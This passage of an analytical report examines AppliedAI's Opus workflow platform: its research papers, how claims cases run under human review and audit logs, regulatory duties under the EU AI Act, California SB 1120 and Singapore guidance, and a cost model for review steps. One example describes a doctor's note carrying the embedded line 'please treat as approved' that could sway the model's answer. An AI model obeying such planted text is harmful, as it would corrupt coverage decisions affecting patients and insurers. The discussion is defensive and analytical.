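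The search can also leave out necessary work. A path is a single chain of tasks, so if the facts, the problems and the risk sit on three parallel branches, a path from input to output goes through only one of them, but the rules need all three. The toy example avoids this by treating the separate model calls as one task. The designers say they simplify by looking for a sequence of tasks, so they presumably put the three findings one after another. Even then, every task adds cost, so the search favours any arrow that skips a task. The method is safe only if every path in the merged graph already includes all the necessary tasks, and the published steps don't include a check for this.

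### Reading intention from business documents

In *Opus*, Kingston, Fagnoni and Altin (February 2025) returned to the problem of working out what the client wants. They dealt with documents that a business already has, which were not written for Opus. A single chapter of a hospital's coding manual might explain who may sign a consultation note, how to count test results and what to do when an insurer rejects a claim.

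The method looks for Workflow Signals, which are clues about an input, a process or an output. For example, "use the signed consultation note" would be a clue about the input, "count each test the doctor reviewed" about the process, and "enter one code per visit" about the output. The system represents the clues as vectors and sorts them into families of known inputs, processes and outputs. It then groups each input with the process and output that belong with it, and each of these triples is a Workflow Intention.

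This lets the system recognise two common problems. An intention is incomplete if the documents lack enough detail about one of its three parts, for instance if a manual explains how to rate a visit but omits the codes to use. A document is mixed if it describes several jobs at once. A manual that covers both coding visits and appealing rejected claims should produce two workflows, because a single workflow would mix up their inputs and rules.

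Kingston and colleagues designed an attention-based network to do all this, and they give the formulas for scoring its mistakes during training. The definitions are useful, but the paper is a plan for a system. It reports no training data or test results, so it gives no evidence that the system can read a real hospital's manual correctly.

The company's next paper, *Opus* (Fagnoni, Altin and colleagues, July 2025), took a much simpler approach. It used ordinary language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and worked only with typed requests. In separate prompts, a model lists the inputs, processes and outputs that a request mentions and groups them into separate intentions. It then writes a workflow for each intention. In the company's own tests, this method did better than asking for the workflows directly. The tests didn't involve the Work Knowledge Graph or the Large Work Model,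 and the paper offers only a hypothesis that adding them would help further.

The July paper also treats missing information more cautiously. In the 2024 design, a network infers what is missing. The July paper instead recommends recognizing that a request is incomplete, then asking the user or looking up the answer before writing any workflow. This is plainly better for a hospital or a bank, because a question takes the client a minute to answer, while a wrong guess about which billing rules apply could affect every case that goes through the workflow.

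### What AppliedAI has kept private

The designers openly acknowledge that they left out the Large Work Model's architecture, training method and training data. They also omit the details of the attention networks that search the graph and write out the intention, and how AppliedAI built and maintains the graph. The paper doesn't cover execution, meaning how Opus runs the workflow it has chosen. Companies have good commercial reasons for such secrecy, but it leaves outsiders able to check only whether the steps make sense on paper, because they can't rebuild the system to test whether the steps work.

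The graph is the most important omission, because the rest of the design depends on it. Opus' *One Platform for the full AI Automation Cycle*, a product page, puts its size at 1,297,221 business processes and says that the Large Work Model was "trained on" it. The page doesn't define a process or say where they all came from. AppliedAI's staff of about 400 can hardly have mapped them by hand. Each person would have had to map more than 3,200 processes, which would take about 13 years at one per working day. So AppliedAI probably extracted most of them from documents with software, bought them, had a model write them, or counted small variations separately. If a model wrote many of them, the graph's arrows would partly record a language model's predictions of what offices do, and the graph would lose much of its advantage over asking a language model directly.

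AppliedAI's descriptions of how it uses customer data are also hard to reconcile. The 2024 design builds the graph partly from "Opus usage". But *Opus by AppliedAI*, a partner's page about the product, promises customers that "your data is only used to make your organization's future workflows better". In May 2026 Opus announced a memory feature that learns from patterns across organisations, with permissions that limit what each agent can see. These descriptions could all be true if AppliedAI keeps a separate private graph for each customer, or if its policy has changed. The graph would improve fastest if it learned from every customer's workflows, but a bank that has spent years refining its fraud checks may not want competitors to benefit from them.

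## How Opus runs and supervises a workflow, and what regulators require

An insurer mostly cares how a generated workflow handles thousands of real claims, so AppliedAI separates designing the workflow from running it. According to AppliedAI's sales page *Insurance*, Opus uses AI "to design the workflow, not to improvise while it runs". The insurer's staff can discuss, change and approve the plan, and every claim is then supposed to follow the approved steps.

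AppliedAI calls one run of a workflow a case, so an insurer that puts 500 claims a day through one workflow has 500 cases a day. (An introductory guide, AppliedAI's *What Is Opus?*, still uses the older word "job" for a run. Since May 2026 a job has meant a person's task within a case.)

Suppose a clinic emails a health insurer a $1,400 bill for a knee scan, with the doctor's note attached. The insurer covers these scans only for patients who have already tried six weeks of physiotherapy. The claim and workflow are invented, but the steps rely on features that AppliedAI documents.

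| Step | Who or what does it | Could an identical claim get a different result? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the amount, date and patient number | Language model | Yes |
| Judge whether the note shows six weeks of physiotherapy | Language model | Yes |
| Send the claim to payment if the answer is yes and the amount is under $2,000, otherwise to a reviewer | Fixed rule | Only if the model's answers differ |
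| Accept, reject or edit the model's assessment | Medical reviewer | Yes |
| Pay the clinic or write to the patient | The insurer's own systems, connected to Opus | Only if an earlier result differs |

### The claim's route through Opus

The clinic's email can start the case automatically. Customers can also start cases from a chat, on a schedule, or through a direct connection from another program, such as the insurer's claims system. A program that connects directly has to label each input with a type, such as text, number, date or file, according to AppliedAI's *Execute Case*.

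The case runs on the latest active version of the workflow unless the insurer picks a particular version, according to AppliedAI's *Initiate Case*. Suppose a manager lowers the limit for automatic payment from $2,000 to $1,000 at noon. The knee claim can go straight to payment if it arrives at 11:55, but it goes to a reviewer if it arrives at 12:05. An insurer that wants to treat a month's claims alike can pin them to one version, but it has to remember to unpin them when its policy or the law changes.

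Next, a model reads the documents. The insurer's staff describe this task in ordinary English, and Opus drafts a blueprint that divides it into smaller steps, with the inputs and outputs needed. Staff can edit the blueprint or turn it into Python code, according to AppliedAI's *Opus Agent*. Here the useful output is a true-or-false value showing whether the patient met the physiotherapy requirement, plus a short explanation for the reviewer.

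A Decision Agent then chooses the path. It can apply either a fixed rule, with no language model involved, or a condition in plain English, such as "if the risk score indicates high risk". AppliedAI's guide to the feature, *Decision Agent*, rightly warns customers against using plain English for important decisions, because Opus may interpret it differently than they expect. The guide's list of fixed-rule operations includes "equals", "contains" and "is empty" but not "greater than", even though the guide gives "amount > 10000" as an example elsewhere. The list is probably incomplete. If it isn't, the insurer can compare the amounts in a short Python step, which is as repeatable as a fixed rule.

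Suppose the model's output is that the patient did not meet the requirement. The case pauses, and a reviewer sees that output, the inputs, and the insurer's instructions on what to check. The reviewer can accept or reject the assessment, and the insurer can let a reviewer who rejects it correct the answer before the case moves on. (AppliedAI's older material calls this an override.) The insurer sets a deadline in hours, according to AppliedAI's *Review Task*. In a variant called the Human Decision Agent, a person picks the path directly.

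Opus can also assign the review to AI agents, which can correct the output without waiting for anyone. AppliedAI recommends a human reviewer where the customer needs judgment or accountability. Both kinds of review cover only the work of agents, people and text extraction, so the fixed rule runs without review. This is mostly sensible, since a rule does the same thing every time. But if someone enters the payment limit as $20,000 instead of $2,000, the rule will apply the wrong limit to every payment.

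The customer decides how many cases reach a person. AppliedAI's material for insurers promises human sign-off on every decision "that counts", but it also says they can choose which cases clear without a handler. AppliedAI's *Healthcare Payer*, aimed at health plans, promises that a person will be involved in every decision that affects a member. It also advertises automatic approval of clear treatment requests and automatic processing of clean claims, both of which affect members. This probably means that Opus provides the review step and the customer decides when to use it. An insurer could set its limits so loosely that its reviewers see almost no cases.

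### The record of the case

The log for each case shows whether each step finished, when it started, how many milliseconds it took, its place in the order, and its inputs and outputs. AppliedAI's *Case Audit Log* describes how another program can retrieve this record. Months later, the insurer could use it to show that the model received this doctor's note, returned "false", and passed the case to a review step.

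Opus's retrievable log alone might not show everything an auditor would ask for, because its format has no separate field for the reviewer's name, the model that answered or the prompt it received. But AppliedAI tells customers in *Governance* that Opus logs every prompt, tool call, decision and override, and that they can export all of it. Both can be true, because the retrievable log is meant for "progress display and debugging" and Opus may keep the rest elsewhere. A careful buyer would still ask for a complete export of one real case before signing.

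A complete record lets the insurer prove what the model answered and what information it was given, but proving why the model gave that answer is much harder. The record can include the model's explanation, which is more text generated by the same model and may not describe how it arrived at the answer.

A case ends when it completes, fails or times out, or when someone cancels it. Since July 2026, a run has stopped automatically when a step fails, according to AppliedAI's release notes, *v2.2 (Jul 3, 2026)* (2026). The rewritten engine can also resume from the point of interruption instead of starting again. This makes a duplicate payment less likely, but if a run is interrupted halfway through the payment step, whether the insurer pays twice would still depend on how its payment system handles repeats.

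### What "deterministic orchestration" fixes

AppliedAI describes Opus 2.0 as a platform for "deterministic orchestration". Orchestration means deciding which step comes next and what data it receives, and a process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. In Opus 2.0 the order of steps is deterministic, but a model's answer within a step can still vary. AppliedAI announced general availability for 30 April 2026, began the release on 4 May and dated the version 2.0 release notes 2 June.

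The company's statement, which TechNode Global reported, describes each process as a directed acyclic graph whose steps bind an agent to "hard-typed input and output contracts", which specify the form of the data a step takes in and returns. The step that reads the bill must return a number for the amount and a date for the scan, and the step that reads the doctor's note must return true or false.

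For the knee claim, Opus can't pay the clinic before the model has assessed the note, and it can't skip reviews on its own. If the model returns "roughly fourteen hundred" where the contract requires a number, a strict type check will catch it. A general-purpose agent with access to the insurer's payment system and an instruction to "handle this claim" would come with none of these guarantees.

But suppose the doctor's note reads "exercises since early March", and the scan took place on 14 April. That is exactly six weeks if the patient started on 3 March but less if they started on the 8th, and home exercises may not count as physiotherapy anyway. The model might answer "true" on one run and "false" on the next, and both answers satisfy the contract. Opus follows the same approved workflow each time, but it pays the $1,400 automatically if the answer is "true" and sends the claim to a reviewer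 if it is "false".

Small variations add up over several steps. In a hypothetical workflow with three model steps, if each independently repeats its earlier answer 98% of the time, all three will repeat in about 94% of runs (0.98³). If the insurer reran 1,000 claims, about 59 would differ in at least one step. Most of those differences might be harmless, but a workflow described as "deterministic" could still produce them.

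The contract also can't catch a wrong answer in the right form, such as $14,000 when the correct figure is $1,400. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes an extreme case of this gap between form and content. A team used a language model to turn shift logs into structured summaries for dashboards and incoming crews. The summaries could seem convincing to a stakeholder, and all of them were valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but none met the requirements of the data contract.

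The rule in the knee workflow also has a subtler problem, because it lets a claim move toward payment based on the model's own answer. Salesforce, the American business software company, uses a similar fixed graph, but in its example a customer gets past an identity check only after a separate function confirms that the check succeeded, so the customer can't get the model to skip it. In the knee workflow, a note containing "physiotherapy complete, please treat as approved" couldn't make Opus skip a step, but it might lead the model to return "true". The insurer could reduce this risk by using ordinary code to look for physiotherapy bills in its own records.

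Running models inside a fixed order of steps is a sound idea, but Salesforce, a large competitor, already has much the same design. This is a little awkward for AppliedAI's investors.

Customers can narrow the variation by converting a step to code or telling Opus to reuse a stored answer when a step receives exactly the same input. They can also have a second agent check the first. Tech Edition's *AppliedAI expands into Asia-Pacific with Opus 2.0 for regulated enterprise workflows* calls Opus 2.0's arrangement "Maker-Checker-Arbitrator", after the banking custom that whoever prepares a payment may not also approve it. Presumably one agent does the work, another checks it and a third settles disagreements. The separation offers less protection than it does among people, though, if all three agents run on the same model and misread "early March" in the same way.

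### Who can change the workflow

An approved workflow protects the insurer only if the wrong people can't change it. Opus sorts workflows, cases, reviews and policies into workspaces, and a user's role determines whether they can view, edit or fully control each kind of item there, according to AppliedAI's *v2.0 (Jun 2, 2026)* (2026). For instance, generating a new workflow through a program requires full permission over workflows in that workspace. AppliedAI calls this attribute-based access control, meaning that permissions depend on characteristics of the user and the item, such as a department. The protection depends on how the insurer assigns these permissions. It could let a manager set the payment limit but not review claims, or it could give everyone full control.

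Customers can also upload written policies, and Opus compares workflows with them, lists violations and proposes changes. If the insurer's policy requires a doctor's review before any refusal, Opus should flag a workflow that sends refusal letters straight after the model's assessment. It is unclear how reliably Opus does this, since matching a paragraph of policy to a diagram of steps takes interpretation.

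Seroul and colleagues describe a stricter version of this check in a research abstract on "proof-carrying" workflow graphs. They point out that an addition to a workflow can look correct by itself and still make a policy impossible to meet later. For example, a builder that can only add steps at the end cannot put the doctor's review before the refusal letter once the letter is in place. In their scheme, every addition updates a certificate that the workflow can still be finished in at least one acceptable way. The guarantee covers how the graph is built, not whether the model reads the doctor's note correctly when the workflow runs.

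Opus's memory feature complicates the separation between designing a workflow and running it. AppliedAI introduced the feature as "design-time memory", which helps agents build workflows. It stores knowledge at the workspace, organisation and platform levels, and the workspace's version takes precedence if they conflict. But according to an Opus announcement, each execution also draws on earlier runs, governed memory and "model-dynamic routing", which presumably means the platform can choose which model handles a task.

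Suppose the insurer's reviewers accept home exercises as physiotherapy throughout March. If the agent learns from their decisions, it may start answering "true" for such notes in April. The workflow's version number and steps would be the same, but the insurer's coverage policy would have changed without anyone approving it. Switching to a different model could have a similar effect. The version 2.0 release notes mention a setting for agents' "self-learning", so customers can apparently turn self-learning off. They probably should for the steps that decide coverage, at least until they can test each change.

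Customers can run Opus on AppliedAI's shared cloud, in a deployment dedicated to them, in their own cloud account, or on their own premises with no internet connection. The last option keeps medical records inside the building but limits the insurer to models it can run there. Dedicated servers help with confidentiality and with laws on where data may go, but they don't make the knee decision more accurate.

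AppliedAI's standard data terms, the *Opus DPA*, include clauses for cases in which the company is the "processor" of personal data and the customer is the "controller". Under data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use the data and carries the main responsibility for it. Similarly, AppliedAI tells insurers that they remain accountable for decisions.

### The EU AI Act

AppliedAI lists "EU AI Act" among its certifications, alongside others such as the security standard ISO 27001. This is strange because the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates particular AI systems according to their use, and for high-risk uses in insurance, providers assess their own compliance, with no outside certifier. A certificate for Opus in general wouldn't show whether a particular insurer's workflow complies.

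The knee claim would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes AI for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. On a plain reading, deciding whether to pay for a scan is neither. The rules would apply if a public health authority used Opus to decide whether someone is eligible for care, or if the same insurer used it to assess new applicants. AppliedAI advertises an underwriting assistant that summarises applications and drafts recommendations, which a health insurer in the EU should expect to count as high-risk.

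For such a system, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Opus' record of each case directly helps meet these requirements, but the insurer still has to make sure that the logs contain enough to trace a problem and that nobody deletes them early.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A review step with a reject button lets them reverse an output but doesn't meet the other requirements, and a reviewer with a target of 60 cases an hour may have no realistic chance to use the button. Under Article 26, the insurer must assign oversight to people with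 the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the system's effects on applicants' fundamental rights before first using it, and tell applicants that it is using such a system.

The Act puts most of its design duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, though, a customer who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk becomes the provider. An insurer that builds its own underwriting workflow on Opus could therefore take on duties it had expected AppliedAI to carry, such as technical documentation and the formal assessment. Its contract with AppliedAI would need to deal with this.

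These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. During 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

### California's limit on AI in coverage decisions

California's Senate Bill 1120 fits the knee claim much more closely. Since 1 January 2025, it has applied to state-regulated health plans and insurers when they use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary, including after the patient has been treated. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's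 recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

In the knee workflow, a model's "false" must therefore never lead directly to a refusal letter. Opus' fixed rules suit this well. The insurer can send every "false" to a review step and use permissions to restrict that step to suitable doctors' accounts. Of the three regimes, this is arguably the best case for deterministic orchestration, because the law requires a particular step at a particular point.

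The software does not ensure, however, that the doctor actually reviews the request. If the doctor clicks "accept" without opening the patient's record, the workflow will still finish normally, but the insurer may have broken the law. An AI review or a claims handler's signature would not satisfy California law, so AppliedAI's general promise of "a human to sign off" is weaker than what the law requires. If the insurer sets up the software to send thousands of requests to three doctors, patients may also wait for care, and "delay" is one of the three things the law forbids.

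Automatic approval is easier to defend, because approval isn't on the list of forbidden actions. But the law, in general terms, reserves the "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals, so a cautious insurer would take legal advice before letting a model approve scans on its own.

The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically and keep it open to state inspection. The tool must not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients or discriminate. Opus' logs would help an inspector see what happened in each case, but the insurer would have to compare outcomes across many cases to find out whether the model wrongly returns "false" more often for patients whose doctors write poor English.

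### Singapore's guidance for financial firms

Singapore, where AppliedAI opened an office in April 2026, has taken a softer approach. In November 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. They are guidance, so a bank or insurer doesn't break a law merely by departing from them. Two of the principles are that firms are accountable for the AI models they buy as well as the ones they build, and that customers should have a way to question an AI-driven decision and ask for a review.

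In November 2025 MAS proposed more detailed guidelines on managing AI risk, explicitly including AI agents, for all the financial institutions it supervises. Boards and senior managers would have to oversee AI risk, and firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI uses, judge how much harm each could do, and apply controls in proportion. Firms would have twelve months to adjust after MAS issues the final version.

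Some of this is record-keeping that Opus can make easier. Its map of a customer's workflows could supply part of the inventory, and its versioning would show which version of a workflow handled a case. If a policyholder in Singapore challenged the refusal of a knee scan, staff could retrieve the case, see the note and the model's answer, and reopen the decision. The insurer would still have to set up the appeal channel, decide how serious a wrongful refusal is, and identify the AI it uses outside Opus.

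The proposed guidelines also call for firms to test AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and manage changes, including when a supplier provides the AI. An Opus customer would have to manage even changes that don't alter the workflow's version number, such as a new underlying model or newly learned patterns in an agent's memory. The insurer can retest the knee workflow only if it knows something has changed, so it would need notice from AppliedAI, or a contract that fixes the model until the insurer agrees to replace it.

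## The company's model of when a check is worth its cost

Opus customers mostly decide where to put reviews, and every review takes time and money. In November 2025 AppliedAI published a mathematical model that could help them decide. In it, Seroul and colleagues estimate how often a workflow will produce a correct output, put a dollar value on a correct output, and subtract the cost of running the workflow. Unlike the path cost in the 2024 design, this calculation includes the benefit of fixing mistakes during review.

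Sometimes the law requires a check regardless of its cost. California insurers, for example, can't save money by leaving doctors out of decisions to refuse coverage. The method can accommodate such rules because it compares only workflows that already meet the customer's constraints.

### From one task to a whole workflow

Each task has two probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that it gives a right result if all the tasks feeding into it were right. The second, q, is the chance that it does so if at least one of them was wrong. For many tasks q is zero, since a program that looks up the wrong account number will return the wrong customer's name. A review has a high q because the reviewer may notice a mistake and correct it.

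If s is the chance that everything feeding into a task is right, then:

chance that the task is right = p × s + q × (1 − s)

When two tasks feed into a third, s is the product of their chances. Two tasks that are each right 90% of the time give an s of 0.81. Working through the workflow in this way gives the chance that the final output is correct, and the reward follows:

reward = chance of a correct output × value of a correct output − cost

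The cost has three parts: whatever the workflow uses up, such as model fees; the running time of its slowest chain of tasks; and its peak demand for things it later releases, such as memory. The customer sets the weight of each part.

### Sorting complaint emails

Seroul and colleagues illustrate the model with a company that sorts complaint emails. The workflow takes in an email, the customer's name and an account number, and produces a support ticket that states the type of request. They assume that a ticket with the wrong type has a 5% chance of getting no answer, an 80% chance of getting a late one and a 15% chance of getting an uninformed one. The customer leaves in 30%, 1% and 5% of those cases respectively, so a wrong ticket carries a 3.05% risk of losing the customer. For a small customer who will bring in $30 over the whole relationship, a correct ticket is therefore worth about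 $0.92.

| | Workflow 1 | Workflow 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Request type, account check, finished ticket | Request type |
| Correct tickets | 92.62% | 92.50% |
| Cost per ticket | $0.00252 | $0.00096 |
| Running time | 6.1 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Reward per ticket | $0.8495 | $0.8500 |

In Workflow 2, a small language model identifies the request type correctly 90% of the time. A larger model reviews its answers, keeping 95% of the right ones and fixing 70% of the wrong ones. This raises accuracy to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 92.5%. The example assumes that the other steps never fail.

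Workflow 1 first extracts the email's subject line, which works 95% of the time, and then identifies the request type. Together these two steps succeed 85.5% of the time, and the first review raises that to 91.4%. The account review is right 99% of the time, so the assembled ticket is correct 90.5% of the time. The last review raises that to 92.6%.

Workflow 2 comes out ahead by a twentieth of a cent per ticket, or about $500 on a million tickets, because it makes fewer calls to language models. Running time has almost no effect on the result, because at the price Seroul and colleagues use for computing time, the 6.1 seconds that Workflow 1 takes cost about a millionth of a cent. They nonetheless comment that shorter running times count for more than reliability in their model.

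### How much a correct ticket has to be worth

The paper gives no break-even points, but its figures are enough to calculate them. Workflow 1 costs $0.00156 more per ticket and succeeds 0.1153 percentage points more often. Dividing the first by the second gives about $1.35. If a correct ticket is worth more than that, the additional reviews pay for themselves. Since a wrong ticket has a 3.05% chance of losing the customer, this corresponds to a customer worth about $44. (The calculation needs the unrounded success rates, because the gap between the two workflows is so small.)

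The paper's enterprise customer is worth $16,000, and a correct ticket for that customer is worth $488. Workflow 1 is better in this case by about $0.56 per ticket. For the medium customer, who is worth $360, it is better by only about one cent per ticket.

However, the review of the account check in Workflow 1 can only do harm. The account check never fails in the example, so its reviewer has no mistakes to fix but still spoils 1% of the correct results. Without that review, Workflow 1 would succeed 92.84% of the time at a cost of $0.00182. It would then beat Workflow 2 whenever a correct ticket was worth more than about $0.25, which includes the $30 customer. Workflow 1 loses because one of its reviews is in the wrong place, so the example is poor evidence that low-value work needs fewer reviews.

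The result for enterprise customers is fragile too, because it depends on the last reviewer fixing 70% of the tickets that are still wrong. Below about 68.8%, Workflow 1 would be both less accurate and more expensive than Workflow 2, so it wouldn't be justified for any customer, however valuable. The last reviewer may well fix less than 70%, because the first reviewer has already caught the easier mistakes in the request type.

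### When a review helps at all

Even a free review can make a workflow worse. Suppose, as in Workflow 2, that the first step is right 90% of the time and the reviewer keeps 95% of the right answers. The workflow's success rate is then 0.855 + 0.1q, where q is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer fixes. Without review the rate would be 90%, so the reviewer has to fix more than 45% of the wrong answers to improve it. The assumed 70% is well above this, but only experiments can show whether real reviewers reach it.

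The same calculation gives very different requirements depending on how good the first step is. In each row of this table, the reviewer changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones.

| First step is right | Share of wrong answers the reviewer must fix |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 95% |
| 99% | Even fixing all of them is not enough |

As the first step becomes more accurate, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to change wrongly. Once the first step is right more than about 95.2% of the time, even a reviewer who fixes every mistake lowers the success rate. A customer who moves a workflow to a stronger model should therefore retest its reviews, because a check that used to raise the success rate could now lower it.

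Adding more reviewers of the same quality doesn't get around this. In Workflow 2, a second reviewer with the same p and q would raise the success rate from 92.5% to 93.1%, and a third would raise it to just under 93.3%. The rate could never pass 93.3%, because at that level each new reviewer would spoil as many tickets as they fixed.

The single review in Workflow 2 costs $0.0008 and raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so it pays for itself if a correct ticket is worth more than about 3 cents. According to Opus' *What are manhours?*, an offshore outsourcing firm typically charges $6 to $15 an hour, so a one-minute human review would cost 10 to 25 cents. If the person were as accurate as the paper's AI reviewer, a correct ticket would have to be worth $4 to $10 to justify that cost. The review would be worthwhile for the $360 customer, whose correct ticket is worth about $11, but not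 for the $30 one. At the page's onshore price of at least $45 an hour, a correct ticket would have to be worth $30 or more, and only the enterprise customer among the paper's three would qualify. A person who caught more mistakes than the AI reviewer would justify a higher price.

The paper's comparison omits another option, having the larger model identify the request type from the start. At the paper's prices, this would cost $0.0008, slightly less than the $0.00096 for a small model and a review. If the larger model alone were right at least 92.5% of the time, the customer would need neither the small model nor the review.

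### How far to trust the inputs

Seroul and colleagues assume that the tasks feeding into another task make their mistakes independently, which is often untrue. A badly scanned letter could lead one task to misread the request and another to misread the account number. If each is right 90% of the time, the formula gives an 81% chance that both are right, but if they always fail on the same letters, the true figure is 90%, so the formula is too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if two reviewers had the same blind spots and the customer gave both the same q. A careful user could correct for this by giving the second reviewer a lower q, which the model allows, but the email example uses 70% for all three.

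They also treat the cost of each task as constant, though they acknowledge that it often isn't, for instance when a task extracts text from documents of different lengths. Opus' *What's new?* describes an agent that reads a 200-page document in full unless the customer sets a limit. The emails in the paper average 100 tokens, the word fragments by which model companies charge. At roughly 500 tokens a page, a 200-page record would contain 100,000 tokens, and reading it once with the larger model would cost about $0.20 at the paper's prices. A review that raised the share of correct outputs by 2.5 percentage points would then be worth its cost only if a correct output were worth at least $8. An average cost is good enough for comparing two workflows over thousands of cases, but an insurer can't use it to identify which cases are too long to be worth reviewing.

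The costs in the example are what a model company would charge, but Opus customers pay by the man-hour, a unit meant to equal an hour of competent human work. Opus lists prices from $1.50 a man-hour to $0.90 for the largest standard plan. If Opus counted the extra tasks in Workflow 1 as one minute of work, they would cost the customer 2.5 cents at the top price, and the break-even would rise from $1.35 to about $22 per ticket. Workflow 2 would then be the better choice for the $360 customer.

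Opus' *Manhours* adds that customers pay only for cases that complete, and only for the path that ran. In the model, by contrast, every run incurs the full cost of every task. But a case can complete with a wrong answer, so customers still pay for some mistakes.

A bigger gap is that the basic model has no branching, although Opus wrote in May 2026 that enterprise workflows "branch, pause, wait for human review" and retry after failures. AppliedAI's guide shows that even an ordinary review in Opus has separate paths for accepted and rejected results. An appendix to the paper handles branches by calculating the reward for each possible route and averaging the rewards, weighted by how often each route occurs.

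This average is useful for deciding whom to review. If the 25-cent human check again adds 2.5 percentage points, it brings in about 2 cents for a $30 customer, so the company loses about 23 cents. For an enterprise customer it brings in $12.20. Sending only the enterprise tickets to a person is therefore better than reviewing everybody or nobody. The calculation gets harder when a model's own answer determines the route, as in the knee-scan claim, because the claims that reach the reviewer are no longer typical. The customer would need separate values of p and q for each route.

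The model also values every wrong output at zero. This works reasonably well for a misdirected email, because the example averages over the ways a ticket can go wrong, but it works badly for an insurance claim. Paying for a scan by mistake costs the insurer $1,400, while wrongly refusing one may leave a patient untreated and put the insurer in breach of the law. An insurer would need to value the two mistakes separately, or the formula could favour a reviewer who prevents many cheap mistakes but causes a few terrible ones.

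The numbers in the email example are assumptions. Seroul and colleagues don't say where they got the 90%, 95% and 70%, or the chances that annoyed customers leave. They conclude that "empirical evaluations" confirm that the model applies to live systems, but they report none.

A customer could measure p and q from its own finished cases. For example, an expert might establish the right answers to 1,000 of them and find that the first step got 900 right. If the reviewer kept 855 of those and fixed 70 of the other 100, p would be 0.95 and q would be 0.7. With only 100 wrong answers in the sample, the true q could plausibly be from about 0.61 to 0.79. That whole range is above 0.45, the level q must exceed for the review to help. But the range is far too wide to choose between Workflow 1 and Workflow 2 for an enterprise customer, because the better choice changes at 0.688. The expert would have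 to check roughly 60,000 tickets to make that choice.

### The four structural penalties

The second half of the model scores how well the workflow is built, using four penalties that each run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The cohesion penalty is high if single tasks do several unrelated jobs, and the coupling penalty is high if tasks depend heavily on one another. The observability penalty is high if records have too little detail to show what happened during a run, and the information hygiene penalty is high if records are full of irrelevant, repeated or private data. Seroul and colleagues define all four in words but give no formula for scoring a task on them, so outsiders can't recalculate their results.

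The paper combines cohesion and coupling into a single score, the square root of a weighted average of the two squared penalties. To simplify the algebra, it assumes that the cohesion and coupling penalties of any task add up to 1, so a task with a perfect cohesion penalty of 0 must have the worst possible coupling penalty, 1. With equal weights, the lowest possible combined score is 0.5, which a workflow reaches when both penalties are 0.5 for every task. If cohesion has weight a and coupling has weight 1 − a, the lowest possible score is √(a(1 − a)). This is 0 only if one of the two has no weight, although the paper describes 0 as the ideal, penalty-free state. Observability and information hygiene have the same problem, because the paper makes the same assumption about them.

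The assumption is also hard to defend on practical grounds. Software engineers try to write components that do one job and depend on little else, and the assumption makes that impossible. It also rules out a record that omits the reviewer's name but is cluttered with irrelevant patient details, and such a record is easy to imagine in a real hospital.

The paper's combined scores for the email workflows are mostly around 0.25, but the lowest possible score with equal weights is 0.5. Very unequal weights could explain this, and Seroul and colleagues don't state the weights they used. More likely, they forgot to take the square root, since 0.5 squared is 0.25 and the score for Workflow 1's records is exactly 0.2500.

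The mistake, if it is one, has little effect on which workflow is chosen, because the penalties only break ties. The paper's third candidate is Workflow 2 with the request-type step and its review merged into one task. It has the same cost and success rate as Workflow 2, but it gets a higher penalty because nobody can see what the reviewer changed, so Workflow 2 is chosen. Substantially different workflows will rarely tie exactly. Workflow 1 has the lowest overall penalty of the three but still loses to Workflow 2 over a difference of a twentieth of a cent, which many regulated firms would pay for a clearer record.

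### Workflow insights

AppliedAI has turned the research into a feature called workflow insights, released a week before the January funding announcement. Opus' *v1.1 (Jan 15, 2026)* (2026) describes it as an AI-powered assessment in five areas, with recommendations for improving the workflow. The areas may be the four penalties plus the reward, but this is a guess because the release notes don't name them.

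Ines, an AI engineer at AppliedAI, wrote in the March 2026 company blog post *How Do You Measure a Workflow?* that the feature applies the paper's results to a customer's own workflow. She said the model relies mainly on giving each task a single responsibility and on information hygiene. Both ideas belong to the penalties, which are the weaker half of the paper. The feature may therefore give useful advice on splitting an overloaded task without telling a customer whether a review is worth its cost. To assess a review, it would need p and q for each task and the value of a correct output, and the customer may not know any of them.

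Opus later announced that workflow insights had become faster and more accurate, but gave no figures for either.

Seroul and colleagues also plan to use the reward and penalties in reinforcement learning, in which a system proposes workflows, receives a score for each and learns to propose higher-scoring ones. Bad estimates would do more damage there, because a search through thousands of workflows will tend to find the ones whose success is overestimated. Suppose a reviewer is estimated to fix 90% of wrong answers but actually fixes 40%. In the email example, the predicted effect of adding the review would be to raise the success rate from 90% to 94.5%, but the review would actually lower it to 89.5%.

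## The company's tests of workflow generation

AppliedAI has published two experiments on generating workflows. The 2024 paper on medical coding compared Opus with five general-purpose language models. In July 2025 the company tested whether models write better workflows if they first split a long request into its aims. Both experiments scored workflows by how closely they resembled a reference workflow. Nobody ran the workflows, so neither experiment can show how many claims or patient visits Opus would get right.

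### Medical coding in 2024

Senior medical coders wrote one reference workflow for coding an outpatient visit. Fagnoni and colleagues then had seven systems each generate a workflow for the same job ten times. Two of the systems were versions of Opus. Opus Large used a bigger Large Work Model and a bigger Work Knowledge Graph than Opus Small did.

Each system returned a list of tasks with titles and descriptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was also one of the systems being tested, judged whether each generated task matched a task in the coders' reference. Each reference task could match at most one generated task.

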